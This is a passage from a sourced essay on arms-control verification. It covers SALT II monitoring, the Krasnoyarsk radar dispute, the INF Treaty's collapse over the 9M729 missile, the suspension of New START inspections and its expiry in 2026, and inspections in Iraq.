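Opponents also pointed to the case of William Kampiles, a former CIA clerk who had sold the Soviet Union the technical manual for the KH-11 reconnaissance satellite for $3,000. Knowing what the satellite could see gave the Soviets a better chance of hiding from it. *The Key SALT Issue*, a press account, reports that Daniel Graham, a former head of the Defense Intelligence Agency, said the sale and the loss of the Iranian posts had seriously damaged American monitoring.

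Other critics distrusted their own government. Garn (1979), a Republican senator on the intelligence committee, titled a talk *The Suppression by the U.S. Government of Information Concerning Soviet SALT Violations*. The committee itself made a narrower finding, that intelligence about possible SALT I violations had in some cases been withheld for a time from executive officials who needed it.

The defenders replied that checking a treaty requires less information than planning for war. The CIA paper on SALT II argued that the United States needed to know only the characteristics of Soviet missiles that the treaty limited, and that this was the key to answering concerns about the Iranian posts. The argument works well for launcher numbers but less well for the five-per-cent rule, because checking it depended on the kind of measurements that the posts had helped to supply.

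The Senate committee's findings support both sides in part. It judged that, under existing Soviet practices, the United States could monitor most limits on numbers with high or high-moderate confidence and most limits on quality with high to moderate confidence. It could monitor a few provisions with only low confidence, and the Soviet Union could make monitoring harder by changing its practices, sometimes without breaking the treaty. But the committee also found that the treaty improved monitoring overall, because without it the Soviet Union could conceal its forces without restraint. This is the defenders' best argument, since rejecting the treaty over inadequate monitoring would probably have made monitoring worse.

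Doubts about verification lost the treaty support, but they do not explain most of what happened. Carter postponed the debate because the Soviet Union had invaded Afghanistan, and American monitoring was no worse in January 1980 than in December. Both governments then kept to most of the limits for years without any inspectors. As a candidate, Reagan objected mainly to the treaty's terms, which he said favoured the Soviet Union, rather than to its monitoring. The treaty might have failed even without the invasion, because its supporters did not have a secure two-thirds majority. Nobody can say how many of the doubtful senators would have voted for it if the United States had kept its monitoring posts in Iran.

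Verification mattered more in 1986, though in a different way than critics had feared. The Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of breaking SALT II by encrypting telemetry and by testing a second new missile, the SS-25. Moscow replied that the SS-25 was a permitted modernisation of the older SS-13. American monitors had seen the tests, but the two sides disagreed about what the measurements meant under the five-per-cent rule. Clearer data might have narrowed the dispute. But the administration also wanted to deploy more bombers with cruise missiles, and better data on the SS-25 would not have changed that.

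Some accusations from this period rest on thin evidence. The Heritage Foundation's *Violating SALT*, for instance, relied on unnamed intelligence experts for its claim that the Soviet Union was deliberately jamming American satellites during missile tests.

The Senate committee warned in 1979 that the ability to detect a violation "would be of little consequence" if the United States lacked the will to pursue it.

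### The Krasnoyarsk radar

There was a much clearer violation of the ABM Treaty, the other half of SALT I. A nationwide missile defence needs large radars to track incoming warheads, and these take years to build, so their construction can reveal a breakout long before the interceptors are ready. The treaty therefore allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country's territory, facing outward. Radars there can warn of an attack but are badly placed to guide interceptors defending the interior. Satellite images could show both a radar's location and the direction it faced.

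In the summer of 1983 an American satellite photographed a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in central Siberia. It stood hundreds of kilometres from the nearest border and faced north-east across Soviet territory. The Soviet government said it was for tracking objects in space, a use the treaty exempted from its limits on where such radars could be built. Reagan reported to Congress in January 1984 that the radar was almost certainly a violation, and a year later he reported that it was a violation.

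Moscow kept to its explanation for years. In September 1987 it let three American congressmen visit the site, where they found an unfinished building that seemed to them poorly suited to guiding interceptors. The dispute continued because the Americans still thought the radar was for early warning, which would also make its location illegal. In 1988 the Reagan administration said it could not conclude a new treaty on strategic weapons while the radar stood. The following September the Soviet Union agreed to dismantle it, and in October Eduard Shevardnadze, the foreign minister, admitted to the Soviet parliament that the radar violated the ABM Treaty. Later Russian accounts suggest the military had chosen the site because one radar there was cheaper than two in the far north.

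Satellites met the American standard of adequate verification. They found the radar only after construction was well under way, but the Soviet Union never brought it into operation, and the United States had years to respond. Satellites could not show what the radar was for, so Moscow could argue that it fell under the exemption for space tracking. Inspectors might have established its purpose sooner, but its location and the direction it faced were never in doubt.

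The six-year delay was political. American pressure made it politically harder to keep the radar, and by 1989 Mikhail Gorbachev's government cared more about getting a new strategic treaty than about defending a decision made under Brezhnev. The ABM Treaty survived the dispute, and the United States left it in 2002 for reasons unrelated to Soviet cheating.

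## When a violation is found but not settled: the INF Treaty

In December 1987, nearly two years before Moscow agreed to dismantle the Krasnoyarsk radar, Mikhail Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty, which let American inspectors into Soviet missile bases. The treaty banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km, both nuclear and conventional, but not similar missiles on ships and aircraft. The United States had been proposing on-site inspection for more than 30 years, according to Harahan's *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty*, the official history of the American inspection agency.

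### How the inspections worked

The two governments first exchanged lists of their missiles, launchers and sites. From 1 July 1988, each had 60 days to check the other's list through on-site inspections. American teams of ten could visit 130 sites in the Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia and East Germany, and Soviet teams could visit 31 sites in the United States and Western Europe. Escorts from the inspected side accompanied them throughout. By Harahan's count, the treaty allowed more than 340 inspections in the first full year. By comparison, a 1986 agreement let 35 states inspect one another's large military exercises, and they carried out five such inspections in 1987.

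Inspectors then watched crews destroy the missiles. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 and the United States 846, for a total of 2,692, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*. The Soviet total included 654 SS-20s, which carried three warheads each. Crews destroyed the last SS-20 in May 1991 at Kapustin Yar, a test site in southern Russia, and the American and Soviet team leaders both signed the inspection report. Each side could keep the warheads and guidance systems for other uses.

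Short-notice inspections continued after the missiles were gone. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation gives the limits as 20 visits a year for the first three years, 15 a year for the next five and 10 a year for the last five. Each side could also post up to 30 permanent monitors at the other's factory gates. The Americans monitored a plant at Votkinsk, where Soviet workers had assembled the SS-20, and the Soviets monitored one at Magna, Utah, that had made rocket motors for the American Pershing II.

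The inspections ended in May 2001 because the treaty limited both the visits and the monitors' stay at the gates to 13 years. War on the Rocks' *How to Respond to Russian Violations of the INF Treaty* argues that a complete ban needed heavy verification while the missiles were being destroyed. An end date made sense if the main danger was a hidden stock of old missiles, which would become less reliable every year without testing, but less so if the danger was a new missile.

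The ban itself had no end date. After 2001 each government relied on its own satellites, radars and listening posts to check compliance. They could also take complaints to the Special Verification Commission, the treaty's counterpart to the SALT commission, but it did not meet between 2000 and 2016.

### The 9M729

The INF Treaty ended over a Russian cruise missile called the 9M729. Most of the dates below come from the Congressional Research Service, which relied partly on press reports for the earlier ones.

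| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-2000s | Russia probably begins developing the missile, according to US intelligence |
| 2008 | The United States sees cruise-missile tests at Kapustin Yar |
| Late 2011 | The Obama administration tells Congress of its concerns |
| May 2013 | American officials raise the matter with Russia |
| July 2014 | The State Department publicly finds Russia in violation, without naming the missile |
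| December 2016 | Russia begins to deploy the missile |
| November 2017 | The United States names the missile |
| 20 October 2018 | President Trump announces that the United States will leave the treaty |
| 4 December 2018 | Washington gives Russia 60 days to return to compliance |
| 23 January 2019 | Russia displays the missile's canister |
| 2 February 2019 | Both countries suspend the treaty, and the United States gives six months' notice of withdrawal |
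| 2 August 2019 | The treaty ends |
| 4 August 2025 | Russia ends its moratorium on deploying such missiles |

The American case combined two kinds of test, each of which could be lawful on its own. The treaty allowed either side to test a sea- or air-launched cruise missile from land if the launcher was fixed and built only for tests. Daniel Coats, the Director of National Intelligence, said in November 2018 that Russia had fired a missile from a fixed launcher to well over 500 km, and had then fired the same missile from a mobile launcher to less than 500 km. But the treaty classified missiles by type, and it defined a cruise missile's range as the farthest it could fly before running out of fuel. If one type of missile had flown in both sets of tests, that type was banned, even if it had never flown a banned distance from a mobile launcher.

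Coats thought that Russia had arranged the tests to hide this. The method also helps to explain why the United States took so long to reach its finding. One flight rarely shows a cruise missile's maximum range, because the missile can turn in flight and come down with fuel to spare, and analysts also need estimates of its weight and fuel. Rose Gottemoeller, then under secretary of state for arms control, told Congress in 2015 that the United States had known about the tests since 2008 but had learned only later in the series that the missile was ground-launched.

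Russia at first denied having any such missile and complained that the Americans gave no details. After Washington published the name, Moscow acknowledged the 9M729 but said it was an upgraded missile for the short-range Iskander-M system. Deputy Foreign Minister Sergey Ryabkov said its longest flight, in September 2017, had covered less than 480 km. At the display in January 2019, Russian officials said the 9M729 was a little longer than the permitted 9M728 only because it had a larger warhead and guidance system. American and NATO officials stayed away, calling the display a publicity event and pointing out that nobody can judge a missile's range by looking at its canister.

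A week earlier, in Geneva, Russia had offered to show that the missile could not reach a banned range. In exchange, according to press reports, it wanted the United States to show that its missile-defence launchers in Romania could not fire cruise missiles. The Americans refused and told Russia to destroy the missile, its launchers and supporting equipment. Andrea Thompson, the American official in charge of arms control, said that inspecting the missile would not let the United States confirm how far it could fly.

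### Russia's counter-charges

Moscow, in turn, accused the United States of three violations. The weakest charge concerned the target missiles, some of which flew about 1,000 km, that the United States used to test its missile defences. The treaty allowed each side to use older rocket stages for research, and the targets had never carried weapons.

The charge about armed drones had more support in the treaty's wording. The treaty defined a cruise missile as an unmanned, self-propelled vehicle that uses aerodynamic lift for most of its flight, which describes a drone quite well. The United States replied that drones have pilots on the ground and return to base, whereas a cruise missile is destroyed when it delivers its warhead. This distinction is sensible, but it relies on more than the treaty's definition.

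Russia's best argument concerned the launchers in Romania. On American ships, the Mk-41 launcher can fire both missile-defence interceptors and Tomahawk cruise missiles. The United States said the land-based version shared some of the ship version's structure but lacked the software, fire-control hardware and other equipment needed to fire a Tomahawk. The Congressional Research Service concludes that the launchers did not meet the treaty's definition of a banned launcher. But it also suggests that the United States might have done more to reassure Russia, because the treaty did not require launchers with different purposes to look different. SALT II had required such visible differences for 31 Soviet tanker aircraft.

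Ryan (2017), in *After the INF Treaty*, thought the United States was on the verge of violating the treaty, if it had not already done so. But even if Russia was right about Romania, that would not have made the 9M729 lawful.

### Iklé's question

Fred Iklé, who later headed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, had described a similar problem more than half a century earlier in *After Detection—What?* (1961). He argued that detection alone would not deter a state that expected to discourage, avoid or withstand the other side's reaction. The injured government might be unwilling to respond because other policies mattered more to it. It would also need evidence that the public accepted as authoritative and impartial. Iklé put little faith in world opinion because its "memory is so short".

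Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question*, summarises Iklé's distinction between two military responses to a treaty violation. A *restorative* response returns the injured state to the position it would have had without the treaty. A *punitive* response leaves the violator worse off than if it had never cheated. Iklé thought restoration was a poor deterrent, and described the cheater's view of it as "heads you lose, tails we're even".

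The same is true in the toy case. If the response only restores the earlier balance, the cheater's loss, L, is roughly zero, and the threshold for p × r rises to 1. The other side would have to detect and answer every violation, and even then the cheater would lose nothing by trying. Punishment lowers the threshold but is harder on the injured side, which in Iklé's view had to be ready to spend more on defence and to risk a faster arms race.

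### Did the United States lack the will or the means?

A lack of will may not fully explain the years between the first tests and the public finding. In February 2014 two Republican senators, Roger Wicker and Kelly Ayotte, asked whether the administration had kept quiet to protect New START, which the Senate had approved in 2010. If so, the administration put another policy ahead of a response. Gottemoeller's explanation, that analysts needed more tests, is also plausible, and it covers the period up to 2011. Neither explanation easily accounts for the administration's decision to wait until 2013 to confront Russia, because by then it had already told Congress of its concerns and New START was already in force.

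Iklé's point about evidence fits the case better. The State Department published few details for years, and America's allies were slow to commit themselves. In October 2018 NATO's secretary general would say only that a Russian violation was "the most plausible assessment". NATO's foreign ministers endorsed the American finding that December, more than four years after Washington had made it public and about six weeks after Trump had announced that he would leave the treaty. Roberts had noted in 2001 that many allies distrusted American evidence of cheating, partly because of disputed accusations in the 1980s. He added that some of them probably found it more convenient to argue about the evidence than to help punish violators.

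The United States had ways to respond, but none was likely to make Russia give up the missile. The Carnegie Endowment (2014) proposed better detection of cruise missiles in Eastern Europe, which would reduce the benefit of the violation without ending the treaty. In 2015 the Pentagon chose broader investments against Russian military activity and said it would make them whether or not Russia returned to compliance. The Congressional Research Service observes that this weakened Russia's incentive to comply, since complying would not stop the new American programmes.

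The Trump administration linked its response to Russian behaviour more directly. In December 2017 it announced measures against the companies involved and began research on an American missile, promising to stop both if Russia complied. The threat was modest. The Pentagon later expected to be able to deploy a cruise missile about 18 months after a first test in August 2019, but expected a ballistic missile to take at least five years. Any missile in Europe would also need a country willing to host it, and in the early 1980s millions of Europeans had marched against the previous American deployment.

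The one piece of evidence that exposure restrained Russia is Gottemoeller's statement to Congress in December 2015 that Russia had not yet deployed the missile because the programme had become public. But Russia may have needed more time to produce the missile, since Coats said only that it had completed the flight tests by 2015. Russia deployed the missile a year after Gottemoeller spoke.

The Reagan administration refused to conclude a new strategic treaty while the Krasnoyarsk radar stood, and Gorbachev's government wanted that treaty. In the 2010s some analysts suggested using New START in the same way, by suspending American participation until Russia returned to the INF limits. But the United States would have risked losing New START's inspections and data, which its intelligence agencies valued. Both sides had also completed their New START reductions by February 2018, so Washington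 could no longer pressure Russia by pausing its own cuts.

That left withdrawal, which at best put the United States where it would have been without a treaty. Stephen Rademaker, a former State Department official, warned Congress that Russia might welcome it. He thought that if Russia wanted to end the treaty, it should have to bear the political consequences. Egel and Vaynman (2021), in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy*, argue more generally that withdrawing to punish a violation destroys the agreement it is supposed to defend. They point out that Soviet violations did not end the ABM Treaty or the SALT II arrangement, and recommend writing penalties into treaties so that the parties can punish a violation without leaving.

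So Iklé was right about the result, but the United States did respond. It protested, penalized Russian companies, and finally left the treaty. None of these steps made Russia worse off than it would have been without the missile.

After August 2019 Russia said that it would not deploy such missiles in any region where the United States had not done so. NATO governments gave the promise little weight, because they believed that the 9M729 was already in the field. On 4 August 2025 the Russian foreign ministry said that Moscow no longer considered itself bound by it, citing American moves to deploy similar missiles in Europe and Asia. (doc.surf's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*, a copy of a wiki page, lists this as the date of Russia's withdrawal, but the treaty had ended six years earlier.)

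### What continued inspection could have changed

The old inspections were not designed to find a missile like the 9M729, so their end is probably not to blame. Russia was testing the missile within seven years of the last inspectors leaving, and War on the Rocks argued that there was now far less verification when it mattered more. But the treaty had given inspectors access only to listed sites. The Votkinsk monitors would probably have seen nothing, since that plant assembled ballistic missiles and a different manufacturer developed the 9M729.

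Inspectors would have had a better chance at Kapustin Yar, where their predecessors had watched the last SS-20s being destroyed. If they had kept the right to visit the range, they might have seen the mobile launcher years before analysts were sure of it. They would still have had to show that the missile could fly more than 500 km, and Thompson was right that looking at it could not settle this. Inspectors who could weigh the missile and measure its fuel tanks might have narrowed the dispute considerably, but Russia would have had good military reasons to refuse such access.

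Inspectors' reports would also have been easier to share. Egel and Vaynman note that a government can show allies the information it gets through a treaty without revealing its intelligence sources. This is the strongest argument that continued inspection would have helped, because NATO might have agreed that there was a violation before Russia deployed the missile. Russia might still not have backed down, since it kept the missile after NATO did agree in December 2018.

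Inspection could have done even less about Russia's reasons for wanting the missile. In 2007 Sergei Ivanov, a former Russian defence minister, told Robert Gates, the US defence secretary, that Russia wanted to leave the treaty so that it could deploy missiles against Iran, Pakistan and China. That year Russia proposed opening the treaty to every country with such missiles. The United States supported the idea in a joint statement, but no other country joined the treaty. Russian officials also complained about NATO's enlargement, its missile defences and its precise conventional weapons, which new land-based missiles could help counter. Some of these complaints may have been excuses, but the missile appears to have had real military uses for Russia.

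The American interest is harder to judge. When Trump announced the withdrawal, he cited both the Russian violation and China's absence from the treaty. Supporters of leaving argued that basing missiles in allied Asian countries would relieve overstretched American ships. Opponents replied that ships and aircraft could already reach the same targets without breaking the treaty. As late as December 2017, a senior State Department official called the treaty a pillar of international security, and the Pentagon began its missile research in response to Russia. China probably made leaving more attractive, but there is little sign that the United States would have left in 2019 if Russia had been complying.

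The treaty's main problem was therefore that Russia wanted the missile and the United States had no response strong enough to make Russia give it up. Continued inspection might have changed how Russia got out of the limits. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Russia may have stayed in the treaty to delay an American response while it finished developing the missile. That plan depended on the United States taking years to be sure of the violation. If Russia had expected inspectors to expose the missile early, it might have given up the programme, but Ivanov's remarks suggest that it could just as well have given six months' notice and left openly.

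## When inspection itself is suspended: New START

INF inspections ended in 2001, on the date the treaty had set. New START's inspections stopped while the treaty still required them, because Russia refused to admit the inspectors. The treaty stayed in force for another three and a half years, so the same limits can be compared with and without inspectors.

### What New START took over from START I

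The United States and the Soviet Union signed START I in 1991. It took effect in 1994 and expired in December 2009. Its replacement, New START, took effect in February 2011, and for the fourteen months in between neither side had a right to inspect the other's missile bases. The Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2018) explains that the negotiators agreed to adapt START I's methods and make them simpler and cheaper. They kept its detailed definitions, its shared database of weapons and sites, and on-site inspections to check the database.

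The comparison below draws on the Arms Control Association's fact sheet *New START at a Glance* (2026) and the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START*.

| | START I | New START |
|---|---|---|
| Warhead limit | 6,000 | 1,550 deployed |
| Limit on missile launchers and bombers | 1,600 | 700 deployed missiles and bombers; 800 launchers and bombers, deployed or not |
| How a missile's warheads count | A number assigned to each type of missile | The number actually on each missile |
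| Short-notice inspections a year, each side | 28, of four types | 18, of two types |
| Test telemetry | Shared openly, with few exceptions | Shared for up to five launches a year |

New START's most important change was in how it counted warheads. Under START I, counting launchers gave an upper limit on the number of warheads but not the true figure. New START counted the re-entry vehicles on each missile (a re-entry vehicle protects a single warhead as it falls back through the atmosphere). A missile that could carry eight warheads but held three now counted as three. Satellites can't detect the difference, so the new limit depended more on inspectors.

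Bombers were an exception. Each counted as one warhead, although it could carry 16 to 20 weapons, because both sides normally kept those weapons in storage and inspectors would have found none to count. The treaty also did not limit warheads in storage, so either side could load more of them onto its missiles if the limits ended, which officials call *uploading*. The cap of 800 on all launchers was meant to restrain a breakout by leaving fewer places to put extra missiles.

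The two sides exchanged full databases every March and September and notified each other of changes in between. For example, the United States sent a notice whenever a heavy bomber left the country for more than 24 hours, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Russia had to give 48 hours' notice before a new solid-fuelled missile left the Votkinsk plant, which helped American satellites follow it. Every missile and bomber carried a *unique identifier*, which made it harder to hide extra ones.

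The Federation of American Scientists' *A Decade After Signing, New START Treaty Is Working* reported that the State Department had counted 328 inspections and 19,852 notifications by the tenth anniversary of the treaty's 2010 signing. The inspections averaged about 36 a year for the two sides together, the most the treaty allowed. None took place afterwards, so 328 is also the final total, while notifications continued until 2023.

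Both countries declared that they had met the limits by February 2018. According to the Arms Control Association, Russia reported 1,444 deployed warheads and the United States 1,350.

### Counting the warheads on one missile

Each side could make ten *Type One* inspections a year at bases with deployed missiles, submarines or bombers, and eight *Type Two* inspections at places that held only non-deployed weapons. The warhead counts took place during Type One inspections. An American count at a Russian missile base went roughly like this:

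1. The United States notifies Russia that a team is coming. The inspectors need visas, and their aircraft needs clearance to enter Russian airspace.
2. At the base, Russian officers declare how many re-entry vehicles are on each deployed missile there.
3. The inspectors choose one of those missiles.
4. The Russian crew lets them see its re-entry vehicles. The crew may cover them to hide their design, but the number must still be clear.
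5. The inspectors count and compare the result with the declaration.

The order matters because the Russians have to commit to a number for every missile before they know which one the Americans will choose. A mismatch would also be much easier to prove than the alleged violations involving the SS-25 or the 9M729, since nobody would have to argue about range or fuel.

Inspectors learn little about the whole force from one missile, however. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Russia had 400 missiles and had put extra warheads on 40 of them. Inspectors who checked ten missiles at random in a year would have about a two-in-three chance of finding at least one overloaded missile. If Russia had overloaded only four, the chance would fall to about one in ten. Inspectors who used other intelligence to choose a base could do better. Even so, the counts were much better at catching large violations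 than small ones, and catching large violations was what the older American standard of adequate verification required.

### How the inspections stopped

In 2020 the two governments agreed to pause inspections because of the Covid-19 pandemic, and neither treated the pause as a violation. In February 2021, after almost a year without inspections, they extended the treaty by five years, the only extension it allowed.

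The United States said it was ready to receive Russian inspectors again from June 2022. Russia sent none, and in August it refused to accept an American team. In November it postponed a meeting of the Bilateral Consultative Commission, New START's counterpart to the SALT commission. On 31 January 2023 the State Department found Russia in violation of the treaty for the first time (Axios, *U.S. accuses Russia of violating terms of nuclear arms control treaty*, 2023).

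President Putin announced on 21 February that Russia was suspending its participation, and Moscow sent formal notice a week later. He cited Western efforts to inflict a "strategic defeat" on Russia in Ukraine, and British and French nuclear weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control* (2026). According to the Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink*, his conditions for resuming were that the United States end its support for Ukraine and bring France and the United Kingdom into arms control talks. Russia said it would still observe the treaty's numerical limits.

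An article on the website of the Russian International Affairs Council, a Moscow think tank, gives a more specific motive. In its account, the suspension was finally prompted by Russia's duty to tell the United States where its heavy bombers were while Ukraine was striking Russian airbases, apparently with the help of American intelligence. American demands to resume inspections added to the pressure. This is a wartime case of the transparency–security trade-off, but it doesn't explain the whole breakdown, because Russia had refused American inspectors in August 2022, about four months before Ukraine first struck the heavy-bomber bases. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation (2024) regards the suspension as merely confirming existing Russian policy.

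Russia had also already questioned American compliance in 2018, when its foreign ministry objected to how the United States had converted some Trident submarine launchers and B-52H bombers so that they would no longer count under the treaty. The complaint had some basis. In the podcast released after New START expired, Lewis says that the changes to the submarines' launch tubes appeared fairly reversible. But Putin's conditions for resuming inspections concerned the war and other countries' weapons, so an American concession on launch tubes would probably not have been enough.

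The United States called the suspension legally invalid and said that Russia remained bound by the treaty. It then took four countermeasures, which the State Department's *U.S. Countermeasures in Response to Russia's Violations of the New START Treaty* (2023) describes as proportionate and reversible:

- From 30 March 2023 it withheld its twice-yearly data from Russia.
- From 1 June it withheld notifications about the status and location of its weapons.
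- It revoked Russian inspectors' visas and their aircraft's clearances.
- It stopped providing telemetry from its missile tests.

Washington still observed the numerical limits, published its own totals, and notified Russia of missile launches under a separate 1988 agreement. The countermeasures were cautious and preserved the rest of the treaty, but they gave Russia little reason to reverse course. Russia had not announced an inspection since 25 February 2020, so losing the right to inspect was a small penalty.

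The State Department knew immediately that Russia was refusing to admit inspectors, because Russia had rejected an American request to inspect. Better sensors could not have detected the violation any sooner. Yet it continued until the treaty expired, because the United States had no response strong enough to change Russian policy and did not want to give up the treaty's limits.

On-site inspection needs the host's help at nearly every step. The host has to issue visas, admit the aircraft, declare its missiles and open one for inspectors. It can withdraw that help whether or not it has been cheating, and for reasons unrelated to the weapons being inspected. The United States showed this too when it revoked the Russian visas. The claim that perfect detection would make treaties self-enforcing depends on states continuing to consent to inspection.

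### Judging compliance without inspectors

American satellites continued to watch Russian bases, but they could not replace the lost information. According to the State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025), analysts no longer had a declared total from the data exchanges to start from, could not count the warheads on a chosen missile, and did not receive notices that a missile had gone into storage or that a submarine had entered long-term maintenance. Such notices showed small changes in the number of deployed warheads, because a submarine's missiles no longer count toward the total once crews have removed them.

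The American estimates became less certain over time:

| Year covered | What the State Department concluded about Russia's deployed warheads |
|---|---|
| 2022 | Probably under 1,550 at the end of the year; any excess in earlier months was not militarily significant |
| 2023 | No large-scale activity above the limits |
| 2024 | No large-scale activity above the limits, with high confidence; probably close to 1,550 for much of the year, and possibly a little over it at times |

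The first entry comes from Air & Space Forces Magazine and the second from the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. The State Department said it could not determine whether Russia had kept to the warhead limit throughout 2024, and called this a serious compliance concern. It also concluded that Russia's violations did not threaten American national security and that the two forces were not dangerously imbalanced.

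The department probably did not publish another assessment before the treaty expired. The Senate had required a report by 31 January each year, so the one on 2025 was due five days before the treaty ended. CBS News wrote in February 2026 that the latest report had come out the previous month. But on 4 February FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, still called the report on 2024 the latest, and the Federation of American Scientists also relied on it after the treaty expired. CBS News may have been describing the report of January 2025. If so, the public American record on Russia's warheads stops at the end of 2024.

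The State Department acknowledged that even with inspections, some uncertainty about the exact number of Russian warheads would have remained, though it called the missing information "uniquely valuable". Russia had declared 1,474 deployed warheads in March 2022, and its last declaration, later that year, was closer to the limit of 1,550. With so little room left, ordinary movements of missiles and submarines could have put Russia over the limit for a while without any plan to cheat. A few extra warheads would also have been militarily trivial. The inspections had therefore mainly made it possible to tell a small excess from none.

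The evidence suggests that Russia mostly kept to the limits without inspectors until at least the end of 2024, nearly two years after it suspended the treaty. It may have expected satellites to reveal a large build-up, or it may not have wanted one. The United States also had more launchers and could add warheads of its own, so a Russian build-up risked prompting an American one. The reports don't show which of these reasons mattered most. They also don't show that the restraint would have lasted, since the American estimates still relied on aging data from 2022.

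### Why the treaty was not replaced

New START could be extended only once, so after that extension it had to end on 5 February 2026 unless the United States and Russia agreed on something new. Talks on a successor had begun in 2021. The Biden administration wanted an agreement that covered all Russian nuclear weapons, including shorter-range ones, while Russia also wanted to discuss missile defence, outer space and non-nuclear weapons. The talks stopped after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

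In September 2025 Putin offered to keep the numerical limits for another year, but not the definitions or the inspections, as Lewis points out. President Trump said in October that the offer sounded "like a good idea", but in an interview published on 8 January he said, "if it expires, it expires", according to NTI, a non-profit group that works on nuclear security. Washington never formally answered. On the day the treaty expired, Trump wrote that American experts should work on a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty".

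Trump's officials objected mainly to what New START left out. Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, said that an agreement without China was "impossible" because of the size and growth of its stockpile. Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that Russia's advantage in tactical nuclear weapons, which the treaty did not cover, put the United States at an "intolerable disadvantage". Trump had been less strict about China a month earlier, when he told the *New York Times* that he would make a deal with Russia alone (Liang, 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*).

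Russia's violations still counted against the treaty in Washington. In January the House Foreign Affairs Committee (2026) complained to Rubio that Russia had repeatedly violated New START and exploited its terms. Some experts cited in the Congressional Research Service's *Extension of New START Central Limits* wanted verification in any new deal. Others thought the United States could accept a year's extension while it prepared to upload more warheads, and warned that Russia could build up faster. Gottemoeller also favored accepting, because she did not want the United States to face a rapid Russian upload while dealing with China's build-up.

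Resuming inspections would have met the objection about Russian compliance but not the ones about China and tactical weapons, which come from changes in the balance of forces or gaps in the original bargain. Meeting those objections would also make verification harder. The Congressional Research Service expects that a treaty covering all types of warheads would probably need intrusive inspections, and Russia had just spent three years refusing more limited ones.

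Moscow first replied that neither side was bound any longer and that both could choose their next steps. On 11 February the foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, told the Russian parliament that Russia would keep to the numerical limits for as long as the United States did. China refused to join disarmament talks. Its ambassador for disarmament, Shen Jian, said that the United States and Russia had to cut their arsenals first, and he urged Washington to respond positively to Putin's offer. China was therefore asking the United States to keep limits that China would not accept, though its arsenal is much smaller. Kang, in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit*, reports that China has more than 600 warheads and that the United States and Russia have more than 5,000 each.

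### Since February 2026

The six-month handshake deal that Lewis and Stein discussed was reported by Axios in a story about talks in Abu Dhabi. Liang writes that the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, confirmed the discussions but American officials did not. The Libertarian Institute's *US Official Says No ‘Gentlemen’s Agreement’ with Russia* (2026) reports that Christopher Yeaw, the assistant secretary of state for arms control, was asked in mid-February whether there was a gentlemen's agreement to keep the limits. "I know of no such agreement," he replied, adding that the decision was still the president's.

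Even if the two sides had reached an agreement, neither could have verified it well. Lewis expected that American submarines might return to sea with more warheads without Russia knowing. In his view, Putin classes the Oreshnik, a Russian missile deployed in Belarus, as intercontinental or intermediate-range as it suits him. Without a treaty, the two governments have no agreed rule for deciding whether such a missile counts.

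The Trump administration proposed talks that would include China. One possible setting was the existing dialogue among the five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the NPT, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor*. Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping first discussed nuclear arms together at the Shenzhen summit on 19 November, in a meeting that lasted a little over an hour.

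On nuclear weapons, their declaration promised only a dialogue, and the text Xinhua published doesn't mention inspection. Hilotin (2026), in *'No winners in nuclear war'*, notes that the declaration sets no format for negotiations and doesn't commit the three countries to a new treaty. Kang reports that China still wants large American and Russian cuts before it accepts limits of its own. Xi proposed regular high-level exchanges and a way for the three governments to communicate in a crisis. Those could help prevent a war caused by misunderstanding, but none of the three would learn from them how many warheads the others had deployed.

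## What inspection gives away: Open Skies

The transparency–security trade-off gives even an honest state a reason to refuse inspectors, and it may have contributed to Russia's suspension of New START. It also makes a refusal hard to interpret, because a state that is cheating and a state protecting other secrets may behave the same way.

### Iraq's palaces

After the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations sent inspectors to Iraq to make sure it gave up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. The United States could not have checked this from outside. Iraq had hidden much of its nuclear programme before the war, and it concealed most of its biological weapons programme for years after it, until Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected over a family dispute.

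During the same years, the United States was secretly helping Saddam's opponents try to overthrow him. According to Coe and Vaynman, who draw on research by Gregory Koblentz, the CIA penetrated the inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people planning a coup. Inspectors needed to see Saddam's palaces because they were large enough to hide weapons work. But he also lived there, and a visit could show how his guards protected him. Inspecting Iraq's Special Security Office was even harder, because it was responsible for both concealing the weapons programmes and keeping Saddam safe.

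Almost all the visits that Iraq obstructed were to sites of this sort. In captured recordings of his meetings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether agreeing to the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, although some intelligence analysts pointed out that Iraq might also fear for the regime's security. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996. In 2002 American intelligence still concluded, almost entirely by presumption, that they were continuing. The lack of evidence seemed unsurprising because Iraq was good at hiding things. The United States invaded the following year and found no stockpiles.

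Coe and Vaynman go too far in concluding that without the trade-off Iraq could safely have let inspectors go anywhere, and that there would have been no war. By their own account, Iraq planned to restart its programmes once sanctions ended, so it had a reason to avoid permanent inspectors even if none of them worked for the CIA. They also argue that enough inspectors could have satisfied Washington, because the Iraq Survey Group did so at modest cost after the invasion, but that group was searching an occupied country whose government had fallen. The recordings and the list of obstructed sites provide good support for their narrower point that fear for Saddam's safety explains much of the obstruction.

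One possible remedy is a neutral inspector who sees everything and reports only whether the state is complying. Coe and Vaynman note that this works only if both sides trust the inspector. The CIA's use of the United Nations teams in Iraq shows how a neutral body can lose that trust.

### The INF talks

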